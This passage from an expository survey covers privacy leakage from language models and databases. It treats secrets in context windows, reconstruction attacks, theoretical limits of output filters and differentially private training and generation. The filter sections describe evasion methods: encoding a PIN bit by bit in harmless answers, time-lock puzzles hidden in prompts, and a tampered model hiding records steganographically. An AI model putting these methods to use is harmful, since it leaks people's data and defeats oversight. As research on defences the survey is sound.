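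They also tried telling the model to concentrate on a different word. With Llama 4, this reduced detection of the real secret to chance, but the decoy word leaked instead. It worked less well for the other models and hardly at all for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The 420 comparisons for each model reuse only 15 stories, one for each word, so a few unusual stories could shift a model's score noticeably. When Holtzman and West used 15 randomly chosen nouns, four of the five main models also leaked, but less, with scores of 60% to 70%.

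### Personal memories

Because people worry more about their health or finances than about a random number or the word "violin", Fairoze and colleagues tested whether answers reveal which personal memories a model has in its context. They used CIMemories, which *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes as a collection of invented user profiles, each with about 100 or more details on subjects such as health, money and relationships. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of 15 memories from one profile and asked it to do tasks such as writing an email to an employer. They then used a decoder to predict from the text whether a given memory had been in the context.

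The researchers scored the decoder by its advantage, the share of memories it correctly detected minus the share of absent memories it wrongly reported. The decoder's advantage was 0.319, while a language model that read the text and looked for signs of the memory scored 0.058. In one example, Claude wrote an email explaining changes in someone's productivity. Both methods detected a memory about taking four days off to attend court, which the email mentioned. Only the decoder detected a memory that the person had read two books about adoption, a subject the email never discussed.

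The gap between 0.319 and 0.058 makes the decoder look more reliable than it is. It detected 64% of the memories that were present but also reported about 32% of those that were absent. If 10% of users had a given memory, fewer than one in five of the decoder's positive results would be correct. The simpler method reported only 2.4% of absent memories. When Fairoze and colleagues adjusted the decoder to match that false-positive rate, its lead was much smaller, with 14% of present memories detected compared with 8% for the simpler method.

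The test also covered only one invented person, and the attacker already had a list of possible memories to check. The test shows that irrelevant memories can affect an email in ways a reader wouldn't notice, but not that an attacker could reconstruct someone's life from their emails.

Assistants with long-term memory also reveal private facts openly. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, invented 288 cases in which a sensitive fact can be inferred only by combining several separate conversations. For example, a user might mention an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, and a directory in a third might show that the code stands for a counselling programme. The assistant was later given an ordinary task that didn't require the fact and was told not to volunteer private information. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending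 on the memory system, it stated the full sensitive fact on at least two of three attempts.

These facts are hard to protect by instruction, because nobody can label them as secret when the assistant first saves the separate pieces. Fairoze and colleagues' attack on numbers, by contrast, works only if the instructions single out a value to protect.

### How this differs from Dinur and Nissim's attack

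Both kinds of attack combine many answers that would be harmless on their own. Dinur and Nissim's attacker solves a system of equations to find many people's records, while the attacks on a context window use statistical inference to find one secret.

In their main experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues placed a four-digit PIN in Qwen3-8B's instructions and collected lists of random even numbers from the model. Because the model's weights are public, they could put each candidate PIN in the instructions and calculate how likely the model would be to write those exact lists, without training a decoder. Each answer changes the odds between two candidate PINs by some factor, as a data-dependent refusal does, and the factors from independent answers multiply.

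Suppose each answer typically favours the true PIN over a rival by a factor of 1.5. One answer is weak evidence, but 20 answers multiply the odds by about 3,300. In the experiment, one to three lists never recovered the exact PIN. With about 20 lists, Bhardwaj and colleagues identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly and ranked the true PIN among their top five candidates in 36 cases. They had first discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit, so an output filter for such matches would have passed all the lists they used. The attack was much weaker on two other small models, recovering one of six PINs on one and none of six on the other.

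Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024) prove a general version of this in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*. As an attacker collects independent answers of the same kind, the remaining uncertainty about the secret shrinks exponentially. The rate depends on the two secrets whose effects on the answers are most similar. If two secrets lead to the same probabilities for every answer, an attacker can't tell them apart, however many answers they collect. Keeping a PIN out of the context meets that condition, because the model's answers then can't depend on it.

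An attacker can tell from the wording of a counting query exactly how the answer depends on the records. But nobody knows in advance how a PIN changes a model's choice of random numbers, so the attacker has to learn this by experimenting on the same model or calculate it from public weights.

Dinur and Nissim's second theorem applies to every system that answers enough varied questions accurately enough. There is no comparable theorem that a model's answers must depend on a secret in its context. Whether they do depends on the model, so some models leak and others seem not to. Accuracy doesn't help settle the question when the answer is a list of random numbers, which can't be accurate or inaccurate.

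In Dinur and Nissim's practical attack, the number of answers needed depends mainly on the number of people in the database. The number needed to infer one secret in a context window depends instead on how many values the secret could have and how well each answer distinguishes between them. Repeating the same question can be enough, because the model's output is sampled anew each time.

A context window can still be vulnerable to Dinur and Nissim's attack if it contains records about many people. Suppose a manager uploads a spreadsheet of 500 employees' performance ratings, and the assistant refuses to disclose anyone's rating but will count the poor ratings in any group. An attacker then has the same equations as with a connected database and doesn't need a decoder. Miscounting by one or two people wouldn't prevent the attack, because it works when errors are well below the square root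 of the number of records, which is about 22 here.

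## Can any filter on answers come with a general guarantee?

A filter can guarantee that certain text, such as a list of phone numbers, never appears in an answer. A system can also limit how much an attacker learns on average from a set number of answers, but the known methods make the system much less useful. Instructions and alignment training, which shape how a model behaves instead of checking what it writes, guarantee no such limit.

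### Instructions and alignment training

No instruction tested so far has reliably stopped every model from leaking a PIN or word in its context. In *TRAP*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2026) argue that no instruction could. In their tests, an AI agent has a document with private details. It must use some of them, for example by entering a passport number in a booking tool, without revealing them to anyone who asks. Of the 22 models they tested, every one that got more than 60% of the tasks right revealed the requested detail at least 73% of the time. However, the basic prompt didn't tell the models to keep anything private. Adding privacy instructions reduced the leakage but made the models worse at the tasks.

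Their theorem supposes that at each step of an attack, the model has at least some probability *p* of doing something that triggers a leak. After *N* steps, the probability of a leak is at least

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If a model has a 0.1% chance of revealing a private detail at each step, the chance that it reveals at least one exceeds 99% after 5,000 steps. Moon and colleagues argue that the chance at each step can never be zero because softmax, the calculation that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, gives every possible token a probability above zero. Instructions and alignment training can lower the probability of a private detail, but they can't reduce it to zero.

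The softmax argument also applies to a model that has never seen the passport number. Such a model gives some probability to every digit, so it could write the right number by luck, but an attacker couldn't tell it from the wrong ones. Privacy depends on whether the right number is more likely than others, which the argument doesn't address.

*p* may also be tiny. If it is one in a trillion, even a billion steps give only a 0.1% chance of a leak. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before choosing one, which reduces the discarded tokens' probability to zero. In Moon and colleagues' experiments, the models always wrote the most likely token where the software allowed it, so the leaks in those experiments had little to do with softmax.

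The theorem also assumes that any model that completes the task must at some point be open to a trigger, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A model that can use a passport number can probably be made to reveal it, but the experiments are better evidence for that than the theorem is.

Moon and colleagues' remedy doesn't depend on the theorem. They replaced private details with placeholders before the model saw the document, and the booking tool filled in the real values afterwards. When they knew exactly which parts of each document to mask, at least 90% of the requested details stayed private, and the models did about as well on the tasks. Some of the remaining leaks came from incomplete masking, and others from details still visible, such as an age and a birth month that helped reveal a date of birth.

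### Three limits on filters

Moon and colleagues also doubt that an output filter can close the gap. A model could paraphrase a secret, encode it, spread it over several answers, or state other facts that let someone infer it. The theoretical results on filters describe three limits, which call for different remedies.

| Limit | Does it affect a filter that judges each answer perfectly? | What would help |
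|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers to enough varied questions determine most records | Yes | Noise, or far fewer answers |
| A filter may be unable to tell whether one answer is harmful | No | A simpler rule, or a filter that has more information or computing time |
| Reducing what attackers learn also reduces what other users learn | Yes | Accepting less useful answers |

The reconstruction theorem is an example of the limit in the top row. A filter can correctly allow a count of 412 diabetics, yet 10,000 correct decisions of this kind can together reveal 10,000 diagnoses. Limiting the number of questions doesn't prevent mistakes on individual answers, since the filter can be wrong about the first one.

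### Judging what an answer means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why a filter may be unable to judge meaning. One is Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it behaves in a given way. Chatbots can write code, so a filter would face this problem if it had to block exactly the code that prints Anna's address when run.

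Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model could write any text of any length, a perfect filter would exist only if some algorithm could always decide whether a text breaks the rule. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases. Real chatbots also limit the length of their answers, so the number of possible answers is finite, and a table could in principle give the right decision for each one. Nobody could build that table, but its existence means that Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a perfect filter for a real chatbot. Amer, Kinczel and Long add that their result sets no minimum for how often a filter makes mistakes in ordinary use.

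Glukhov and colleagues' other argument does cover answers of limited length. Suppose a user tells the model to encode its answers in a way the user can reverse, so that "The garden is quiet today" could mean "Anna has diabetes". If a filter must block encoded versions of forbidden texts but doesn't have the code, any text could be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so the filter has to block everything or nothing.

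This proof assumes that the model can follow any instruction to encode its answer and that the filter checks only the answer. A filter that also checks the request might detect the code, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover this case. But a filter on answers alone can't prevent the attack if it allows even two different outputs. The user can ask the model to write one of them if the first binary digit of a PIN is 1 and the other if it is 0, then repeat this for each remaining binary digit. Fourteen harmless-looking answers can reveal a four-digit PIN.

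The two papers are compatible because Amer and colleagues consider a fixed set of forbidden texts, whereas in the coding argument, whether a text is forbidden depends on what the reader can decode. Privacy usually depends on the reader too, which no fixed list of texts can capture. For example, "Mr. X has the same illness as his brother" reveals a diagnosis to anyone who knows what the brother has, but very little to others.

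A rule about actions is easier to enforce. Software that checks every database query and can block any of them will enforce a ban on reading the diagnosis column without errors. But that ban would also stop the hospital from counting its diabetic patients.

### Filters weaker than the model

Companies run filters on a huge number of messages, so they have good reason to make them smaller and faster than the model itself. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that an attacker can sometimes exploit this difference. Their attack on filters that check prompts works as follows:

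1. The attacker seals a forbidden request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to open. Opening it might mean squaring a number a million times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two prime factors of *n* and can take a shortcut.
2. The sealed request looks like a string of random bits. The attacker uses these bits to choose among likely words while writing an ordinary-looking prompt.
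3. The model recovers the bits from the words, spends the time needed to open the puzzle, and carries out the request.

A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without solving it, the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that nobody can find a general shortcut for such puzzles, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

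Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) has a much broader title than this theorem supports. The theorem shows that no fast filter is good enough for some models, but those models have to be built to look for hidden puzzles in their prompts. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be "contrived". They also prove versions of the theorem for filters with far more computing time, but in these the model helps the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a key for encrypting requests.

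The theorem about output filters applies even to filters that take longer to run than the model. It states that for any model, there is another model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. However, these answers are harmful because of a message locked in a puzzle that no efficient program could solve. The proof assumes that the message affects the outside world anyway. This assumption makes some sense for a business plan whose consequences nobody can foresee, but not for privacy, because a diagnosis hasn't leaked if no reader can decode it.

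Ball and colleagues based part of their construction on a related 2024 method by Zamir that is more worrying for privacy. It hides a message in a model's output so that only someone with a secret key can find it. Someone who tampered with a hospital's model could use this method to send out patient records in letters that looked normal to any filter. To detect this, the hospital would have to check the model itself, which fits Ball and colleagues' general conclusion that filters can't guarantee safety without access to a model's internal workings.

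### Measuring what an attacker infers

The limits on judging single answers don't settle how much an attacker can learn from answers that a filter rightly allows. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) use the term "inferential adversary" for someone who draws forbidden conclusions from permitted answers. They developed the theory with dangerous knowledge in mind, but the mathematics applies to any secret.

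Let *A* be the set of forbidden conclusions. For each conclusion *a*, let *p*(*a*) be the attacker's belief in it before asking any questions, as a probability, and *p′*(*a*) the belief afterwards. The leakage is

$$\sum_{a \in A} p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

If the attacker's belief that Mr. X has diabetes rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is about 2 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only 0.02 nats because the attacker still thinks Mr. X probably doesn't have diabetes.

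Expected leakage is the average of this quantity over all the answers the system might give. A system meets Glukhov and colleagues' standard if its expected leakage over *k* questions is at most ε for any choice of questions and any attacker whose initial beliefs belong to a specified collection. Because this ε limits an average, it is weaker than the ε in differential privacy, which limits the probability of every possible result.

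The measure suits dangerous knowledge better than personal data, because it counts only growing confidence in forbidden conclusions. If the only forbidden conclusion is that Mr. X has diabetes, an answer that proves he doesn't have it counts as no leak. Protecting his diagnosis either way requires counting both conclusions. Counting every possible conclusion turns the measure into mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

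### How leakage adds up

Suppose each answer on its own has an expected leakage of at most ε. Glukhov and colleagues' composition theorem states that the expected leakage of *k* answers together is at most

$$k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j$$

Here *D*ⱼ is how much answer *j* and the earlier answers reveal about each other to someone who already knows the secret. These terms are zero if the secret determines every answer, or if the answers are independent once the secret is fixed.

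The dependence terms can be large for counts from a database. The two counts that exposed Mr. X were 412 with him and 411 without him. An attacker who knows little about the other patients learns almost nothing about him from either count alone. But someone who knows whether he has the sickle cell trait can work out either count from the other, so the dependence term is large. An operator who added up only the leakage from each separate answer would wrongly conclude that the pair was safe.

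The proof has a gap in its last step, which sums over all possible conclusions, including permitted ones. This works for mutual information but not clearly for the one-sided measure. The theorem also assumes the questions are fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can choose each question after reading the previous answer.

*Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) avoids dependence terms by imposing the stricter condition that each answer's leakage stay within its limit even for someone who has seen all the earlier answers. Total leakage, measured by how much the secret changes the probability of any set of answers, is then at most the sum of these limits. The count of 411 would fail a strict limit because it exposes Mr. X to anyone who has seen the count of 412. But checking this condition means tracking every answer the system has already given, as a query auditor does.

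### Withholding answers at random

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a mechanism that keeps expected leakage below a chosen limit. It gives the real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank. If the most revealing possible answer has an expected leakage of *L*, the right probability is

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L},\, 1\right)$$

For example, suppose *L* is 0.5 nats, about what an answer leaks when it raises an attacker's belief from 50% to 88%, and the operator allows a total of 1 nat over 100 questions. If the dependence terms are zero, each question can leak 0.01 nats, so *t* is 0.01/0.5, or 2%, and the system withholds 98% of its answers.

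The blanks themselves reveal nothing, because they don't depend on the data, but they affect honest users as much as attackers. If a blank is worthless to a user, the system is 2% as useful as before.

Even this doesn't give strong protection. Someone who asks 100 questions has an 87% chance of getting at least one real answer. Whether 1 nat is a small limit also depends on the secret. A yes-or-no fact at even odds contains 0.69 nats, so the limit would allow a system to reveal it completely. A four-digit PIN contains 9.2 nats, so a system could reveal the whole PIN 10% of the time, and nothing otherwise, and stay within the limit.

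The operator also has to know *L*. For a language model, that means finding the most revealing answer to any prompt, for every attacker in the specified collection. If the operator underestimates *L*, the guarantee fails.

Mechanisms more selective than random withholding could do better. Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much an honest user can learn under any mechanism that meets their standard. The limit is low when the information the user wants is nearly the same as the secret, and higher when the two have little in common. A doctor who asks for Mr. X's diagnosis can't learn much more than an attacker who asks for it, unless the answer is a permitted one, such as that he is healthy. A manager who asks about waiting times might lose very little information. Random withholding doesn't use this difference because it treats both questions alike.

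### A leakage budget for text

A system can limit how much private data influences its answers instead of withholding them. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a small model on the user's computer reads a private document, while a larger model in the cloud receives only the question and the answer so far. The two models write the answer together. For each token, a ledger measures how far the document shifts the probabilities away from a public version based only on the cloud model's predictions, and each shift uses up part of a budget. When the budget runs out, the document has no further influence on the answer.

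With a budget of 4 nats, an attacker who reads one answer has at most a 34% chance of guessing a random six-digit code in the document, compared with one in a million without the answer. The budgets for separate answers add up, so four answers can use 16 nats. The code contains only 13.8 nats of information, so the guarantee no longer rules out full disclosure. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the code didn't appear in any answer with a budget of 4 or 16 nats, so the system can reveal less than its guarantee allows.

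Yuan and colleagues measured how limiting leakage affects accuracy on school maths problems, hiding the numbers from the cloud model. The smaller of their two local models solved 41% of the problems on its own. With the cloud model's help and no limit on leakage, it solved 83%, compared with 92% for the cloud model when given the full problem. But the answers used 52 to 72 nats on average, because the worked solutions repeated the private numbers. With a limit of 16 nats or less, the system did little better than the cloud model without the numbers. A limit of 64 nats preserved about two thirds of the gain.

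The loss is smaller when an answer needs fewer private details. In one test with questions about private documents, a budget of 16 nats preserved the whole gain, though the gain was smaller to begin with.

The ledger requires a version of the answer that doesn't use the private data. The system can easily produce one when the data is a document, by running a model without it. This is much harder when the data is in the trained weights, because it generally means training another model without that data.

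## Which safeguards do bound what can be learned about a person?

A system can bound what anyone learns about a person by adding noise scaled to how much that person's data can change the output, or by leaving the data out altogether. The noise can be added to database answers, to the decision to refuse, to a model's training, or to its selection of each word. How much accuracy this loses depends mainly on how many people's data an answer draws on. The noise barely affects statistics about thousands of people but makes an answer about one person useless.

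### Noise on counts

Adding or removing one patient changes a hospital's count of diabetics by at most one. To give that count with a privacy loss of ε, the system can add noise from a Laplace distribution centered on zero, with an average size of 1/ε people. With ε = 0.1, the average error is 10 people, and about one answer in 20 is off by more than 30. The errors are the same size whether the hospital has 500 patients or five million.

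Totals need more noise, because one person can affect them more. If salaries go up to £200,000, a payroll total with ε = 0.1 needs noise of about £2 million. That is only 0.5% of a £400 million payroll, but it would swamp the total for a team of ten. The system also has to count any higher salary as £200,000, or a single salary of £5 million could show through the noise.

Suppose the hospital gives 100 counts, each with ε = 0.1. Under basic composition, their combined ε is 10, so one patient's record can change the probability of a set of answers by a factor of about 22,000. For example, an attacker who asks the same question 100 times and averages the replies reduces the typical error from 10 people to about one. A sharper composition theorem gives a combined ε of about 6.3, with δ at one in a million, which is still weak protection. To keep the combined ε at 1, each answer would need noise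 of about 100 people under basic composition, or 54 under the sharper theorem.

A system can save its noisy answers and return the saved one when someone repeats a question, which uses none of the privacy budget because it reveals nothing new. If it fails to recognise a reworded question, it uses more of the budget but doesn't break the guarantee. Once the budget runs out, it has to refuse all new questions. If every new answer uses the same fixed amount of the budget, this refusal depends only on how many new questions people have asked, so it reveals nothing about the patients.

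### Refusals with noise

A refusal that depends on the data can also satisfy differential privacy if the system adds noise to the decision. Suppose a hospital's system refuses to say anything about groups with fewer than 200 diabetics. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, explain a method that would make these refusals private:

1. The system adds noise to the limit of 200 and keeps the result secret.
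2. For each question, it adds fresh noise to the true count and compares this with the noisy limit.
3. If the noisy count is below the limit, it refuses. Otherwise, it says that the count is above the limit.
4. It stops completely after a set number of counts have passed.

All the refusals together draw on the privacy budget only once, however many there are. Adding one patient raises each count by at most one, so raising the secret limit by one would keep every refused question refused. The noise on the limit therefore protects the patient across all the refusals. The same adjustment can't also cover the counts that pass, so each of those uses up more of the budget.

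Noise sometimes makes the system refuse a count that should have passed, or pass one that it should have refused. If ε = 1 and the system stops after the first count that passes, a standard bound gives a 95% chance that none of 10,000 decisions is wrong by more than about 103 people. For a million decisions, the figure rises only to 140.

A system can use this test to answer far more questions than its privacy budget would otherwise allow. It predicts each answer from earlier ones and privately tests whether the prediction is close enough. If it is, the system gives the prediction without using any more of the budget. If not, it uses some of the budget to give a fresh noisy answer. This is consistent with Dinur and Nissim's theorems, because the errors across a huge number of varied questions are still slightly larger than √*n*.

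The technique is easy to get wrong. Of the six versions that Lyu and colleagues compared, only two gave the intended guarantee, and one of those was their own. Three had no finite ε; one published the noisy count it had used in the test, and the other two let any number of counts pass. The fourth faulty version had a true ε about 75 times the stated one if 50 counts passed. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof for a version in which the questions don't depend on earlier replies.

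Another method, propose-test-release, suits answers that noise would ruin, such as the most common diagnosis in a hospital. As *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (2016) explains, the system calculates how far the data is from giving a different answer, which here means how many patients would have to be added or removed. Since that number is also private, the system adds noise to it. If the noisy number is large enough, the system gives the exact answer. Otherwise, it refuses.

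With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, the system answers only if the noisy number exceeds about 14. It will almost certainly answer "flu" if flu leads by 60 patients, and almost certainly refuse if flu leads by three. A refusal suggests that the lead is small, but one patient can change the lead by at most one, so each patient has little effect on the chance of a refusal. In the earlier example with three bonuses, removing one person can always change the highest bonus, so this method would nearly always refuse.

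*Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions* (2021) describes a version of propose-test-release for numerical answers such as medians. The system proposes a limit on how much one person could change the answer, privately tests whether the data is safely within that limit, and then adds noise to match. *Renyi Differential Privacy of Propose-Test-Release* (2022) notes that the textbook method refuses to answer when the test fails, and describes an alternative that gives a noisy answer by another method. *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (2018) combines propose-test-release with the sparse vector technique, so that only questions whose answers a few records could change count against the privacy budget. The system stops after a set number of those questions.

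### Private training

To protect personal data in the weights, the noise has to be added during training. Ordinary training calculates how to change the weights so that the model predicts each passage of text better. The usual private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), shrinks any of these changes that exceed a fixed size. It then sums the changes for a large batch of passages, adds random noise to the total, and uses the result to adjust the weights. One passage can therefore move the weights only slightly, and the noise hides that movement. The privacy losses from all the training steps add up to an ε for the finished model.

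This ε doesn't grow when people use the model, because the weights are the differentially private output and every answer is computed from them without going back to the training records. The same bound therefore covers ten thousand questions, a prompt that gets past refusal training, and an attacker who downloads the weights. In a database system, ε grows with new answers because the system goes back to the original records to compute them.

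Google used this method for all of the initial training of VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (very roughly 750 words). The guarantee for each sequence has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a particular sequence was in the training data can become at most 88% sure.

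The δ is less reassuring because it should be far smaller than one divided by the number of training sequences, and it is about equal to that. The 13 trillion tokens of training data make about 12.7 billion sequences. A method that published about one sequence in full could therefore satisfy the stated numbers, although DP-SGD doesn't behave like that, because it adds noise at every step.

When the VaultGemma team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. They detected memorisation in every other Gemma model they compared. But VaultGemma's benchmark scores were much lower than those of Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, and close to those of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

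| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |

Some of the gap may be due to Gemma 3's newer design. The team estimates that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

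Private fine-tuning takes less computation than making the original training private, because it covers only a smaller collection of text. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), presented at a conference in June 2026, describes a way to do this with the software Google used for VaultGemma. The VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee doesn't cover anything the model memorised in its original training.

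### Protecting a sequence or a person

VaultGemma's guarantee protects each sequence, but information about one person can appear in many sequences. According to *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model will answer much as if it had never trained on that sequence, but it will generally be able to provide a fact that appears in many.

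Privacy losses add up across sequences as they do across answers. If someone's address is in ten sequences, the combined ε can be as high as 20, which is practically no guarantee. The VaultGemma team included some documents up to seven times and treated each copy as separate, so the combined ε for a short document could be 14. Lukas and colleagues had found the same weakness in privately fine-tuned models.

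Developers can protect each person's data as a whole, rather than each passage separately, if they know which data belongs to whom. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, says that protection for each user often gives the most meaningful guarantee. One way to provide it is to limit how many examples each user contributes. If the limit is one, the ε for an example is also the ε for a user.

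This works for customer messages linked to accounts, but an email thread may involve five people. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose training examples when each may have several users, so that no user is associated with more than a fixed number of the chosen examples. A simple method that adds examples one at a time did about as well as more elaborate ones in most settings. But someone first has to identify everyone connected with each example. Protecting the people who wrote three emails about Anna's illness does not protect Anna unless she is also counted as connected with those emails. Nobody has a list linking web pages to everyone they mention, so it would be much harder to guarantee each person's protection in a model's initial training.

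It is also uncertain how much accuracy a model would lose with such protection. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), the research behind VaultGemma's design, notes that its experiments best represent a fixed number of users who each supply unlimited text, far more than real users supply.

### The cost in accuracy

The main objection to private training is that it makes models too inaccurate, and recent evidence supports this. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and measured what share of their statements were correct, mainly by comparing them with the Wikipedia articles. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although all the Wikipedia articles appeared after its release.

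They also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. For articles about recent AI products, ordinary fine-tuning raised its score from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it only to 33.8% with an ε of 16, and lowered it to 31.6% with an ε of 8. These differences are small and partly uncertain, but private training seems to have removed most of the benefit.

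The privately trained models left out facts they had failed to learn and made up others. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible words, some of which are wrong. In a separate small-scale test, GPT-2 learned none of a set of invented facts when ε was 13 or less, even those it had seen 900 times. VaultGemma, however, did learn some facts at an ε of 2, because noise matters less when each training step combines half a million sequences.

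*On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that, for two idealised language-learning tasks, (ε, δ)-differential privacy doesn't reduce the rate at which learning improves with more data. But a developer can't work out from this result how much data or computing power a real model would need.

In practice, only some of the training needs to be private. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning didn't noticeably damage what GPT-J had learned earlier. A hospital could therefore take an ordinary public model, use private fine-tuning to teach it how doctors write letters, and keep patients' details in a database where authorized staff can look them up exactly. This avoids most of the loss, but the public model's original training data remains unprotected.

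Developers can also accept a larger ε, which may no longer hide whether someone's data was in the training set but can still prevent an attacker from reconstructing that data.

### What a larger ε still prevents

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, calculate how much differential privacy limits reconstruction. Let *p* be the attacker's chance of guessing a secret correctly without seeing the system's output. If δ is zero, the chance after seeing the output is at most

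$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 1/p}$$

The table applies this formula to secrets whose possible values are all equally likely.

| Secret | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no fact | 73% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| Two digits | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| Four digits | 0.03% | 1.5% | 69% |
| Nine digits | 0.0000003% | 0.000015% | 0.002% |

Nine random digits remain fairly safe even at an ε of 17, where the chance of guessing them is at most 2.4%. An ε of 5 could therefore be reasonable for protecting account numbers but not diagnoses. These figures use a definition of ε based on replacing one person's record with another. If the stated ε covers only adding or removing a record, the ε for replacement can be up to twice as large.

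Common secrets are less safe than random ones of the same length. If one person in ten uses the password "123456789", an ε of 1 allows an attacker's chance of guessing it to rise from 10% to 23%. Swanberg and colleagues found a similar pattern for names in company emails, where an ε of 5 allowed an attack little success on a typical name but much more on the most predictable one.

The bound also covers attacks on many people at once, if their secrets are independent. Suppose each of 10,000 people has a secret bit set by a fair coin toss, and all the answers together have an ε of 1. An attacker can expect to get at most about 7,300 bits right, compared with 5,000 by guessing. At an ε of 0.1, the limit is about 5,250. Dinur and Nissim's attack could recover nearly all the bits from answers that were accurate enough.

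Another kind of attack tries to describe exactly one person in the data. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) restates Cohen and Nissim's bound on the chance that this succeeds. If the data covers 10,000 people and the attacker must use a description that would fit only one in a billion people, that chance is at most about 1 in 27,000 when ε is 1 and δ is one in a billion.

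In *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) found that reconstructing records that contain many numbers, such as images, becomes possible at a fairly definite level of privacy loss. They use a related measure of that loss, ρ, and assume the attacker knows every record except one. Accurate reconstruction is impossible while ρ is far below the record's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent numbers it contains. When ρ is far above that dimension, a simple attack succeeds against a basic statistical model.

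For a record of 1,000 independent, normally distributed measurements and ρ = 100, the attacker's average squared error is at least 82% of what it would be if they guessed the mean for every measurement. At ρ = 1,000, the minimum falls to about 14%. Most privacy research uses a ρ of around 1, so a developer could add much less noise than usual and still prevent accurate reconstruction of such a record. If the only unknown part is one diagnosis, however, the effective dimension is about one, and the developer can't reduce the noise in this way.

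### Private answers from documents in the context

A system can also protect documents in the context window by adding randomness to what the model writes. Suppose an assistant has 100 patients' letters and a user asks it to summarise common complaints. If the model reads all the letters in a single prompt, one unusual letter could determine the next word. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) instead has the model process private texts in separate prompts, then averages the resulting scores for each possible next token. *InvisibleInk* (2025) shows that a model's usual random choice of tokens can provide the necessary randomness if the system limits how much the private text can change the scores.

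Suppose each letter can move the scores up or down by at most 5 points. Replacing one of the 100 letters then changes the average by at most 0.1, and at the usual level of randomness each token has an ε of at most 0.2. A 500-token answer could have an ε of 100, or about 46 under the sharper composition theorem. With 10,000 letters, the same answer would have an ε of 1, so a total budget of 10 would allow ten answers, but the model would have to process 10,000 prompts for every token. Even with fewer prompts, this takes a lot of computation. *InvisibleInk* reports that an earlier method needed at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary generation to produce readable text.

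A system can save privacy budget by using a public model's prediction whenever the sparse vector technique shows that it is close enough to the private one. *SynBench* (2025) tried this on PSYTAR, a dataset of about 5,000 items on patients' experiences of psychiatric drugs. The published settings didn't produce coherent text. With settings that did, the system used the private prediction about 90% of the time and ran out of budget before it had produced enough text to represent the whole dataset.

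When this kind of generation works, the system can write one set of artificial letters and then use only those to answer questions. Users can ask any number of questions without further loss of privacy. They can learn from the artificial letters that many patients complain of headaches, but they can't reliably learn what a particular patient wrote.

The strength of a guarantee also depends on the unit it protects. *DP-MIND* (2026) describes several methods that protect individual tokens in a prompt, which may do little for a patient whose illness is clear from fifty different words. The paper also reports that existing methods don't systematically handle contexts of a million tokens. Ramesh and colleagues add that a guarantee remains hard to maintain over many questions when a model retrieves private documents to answer them.

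### Keeping data out

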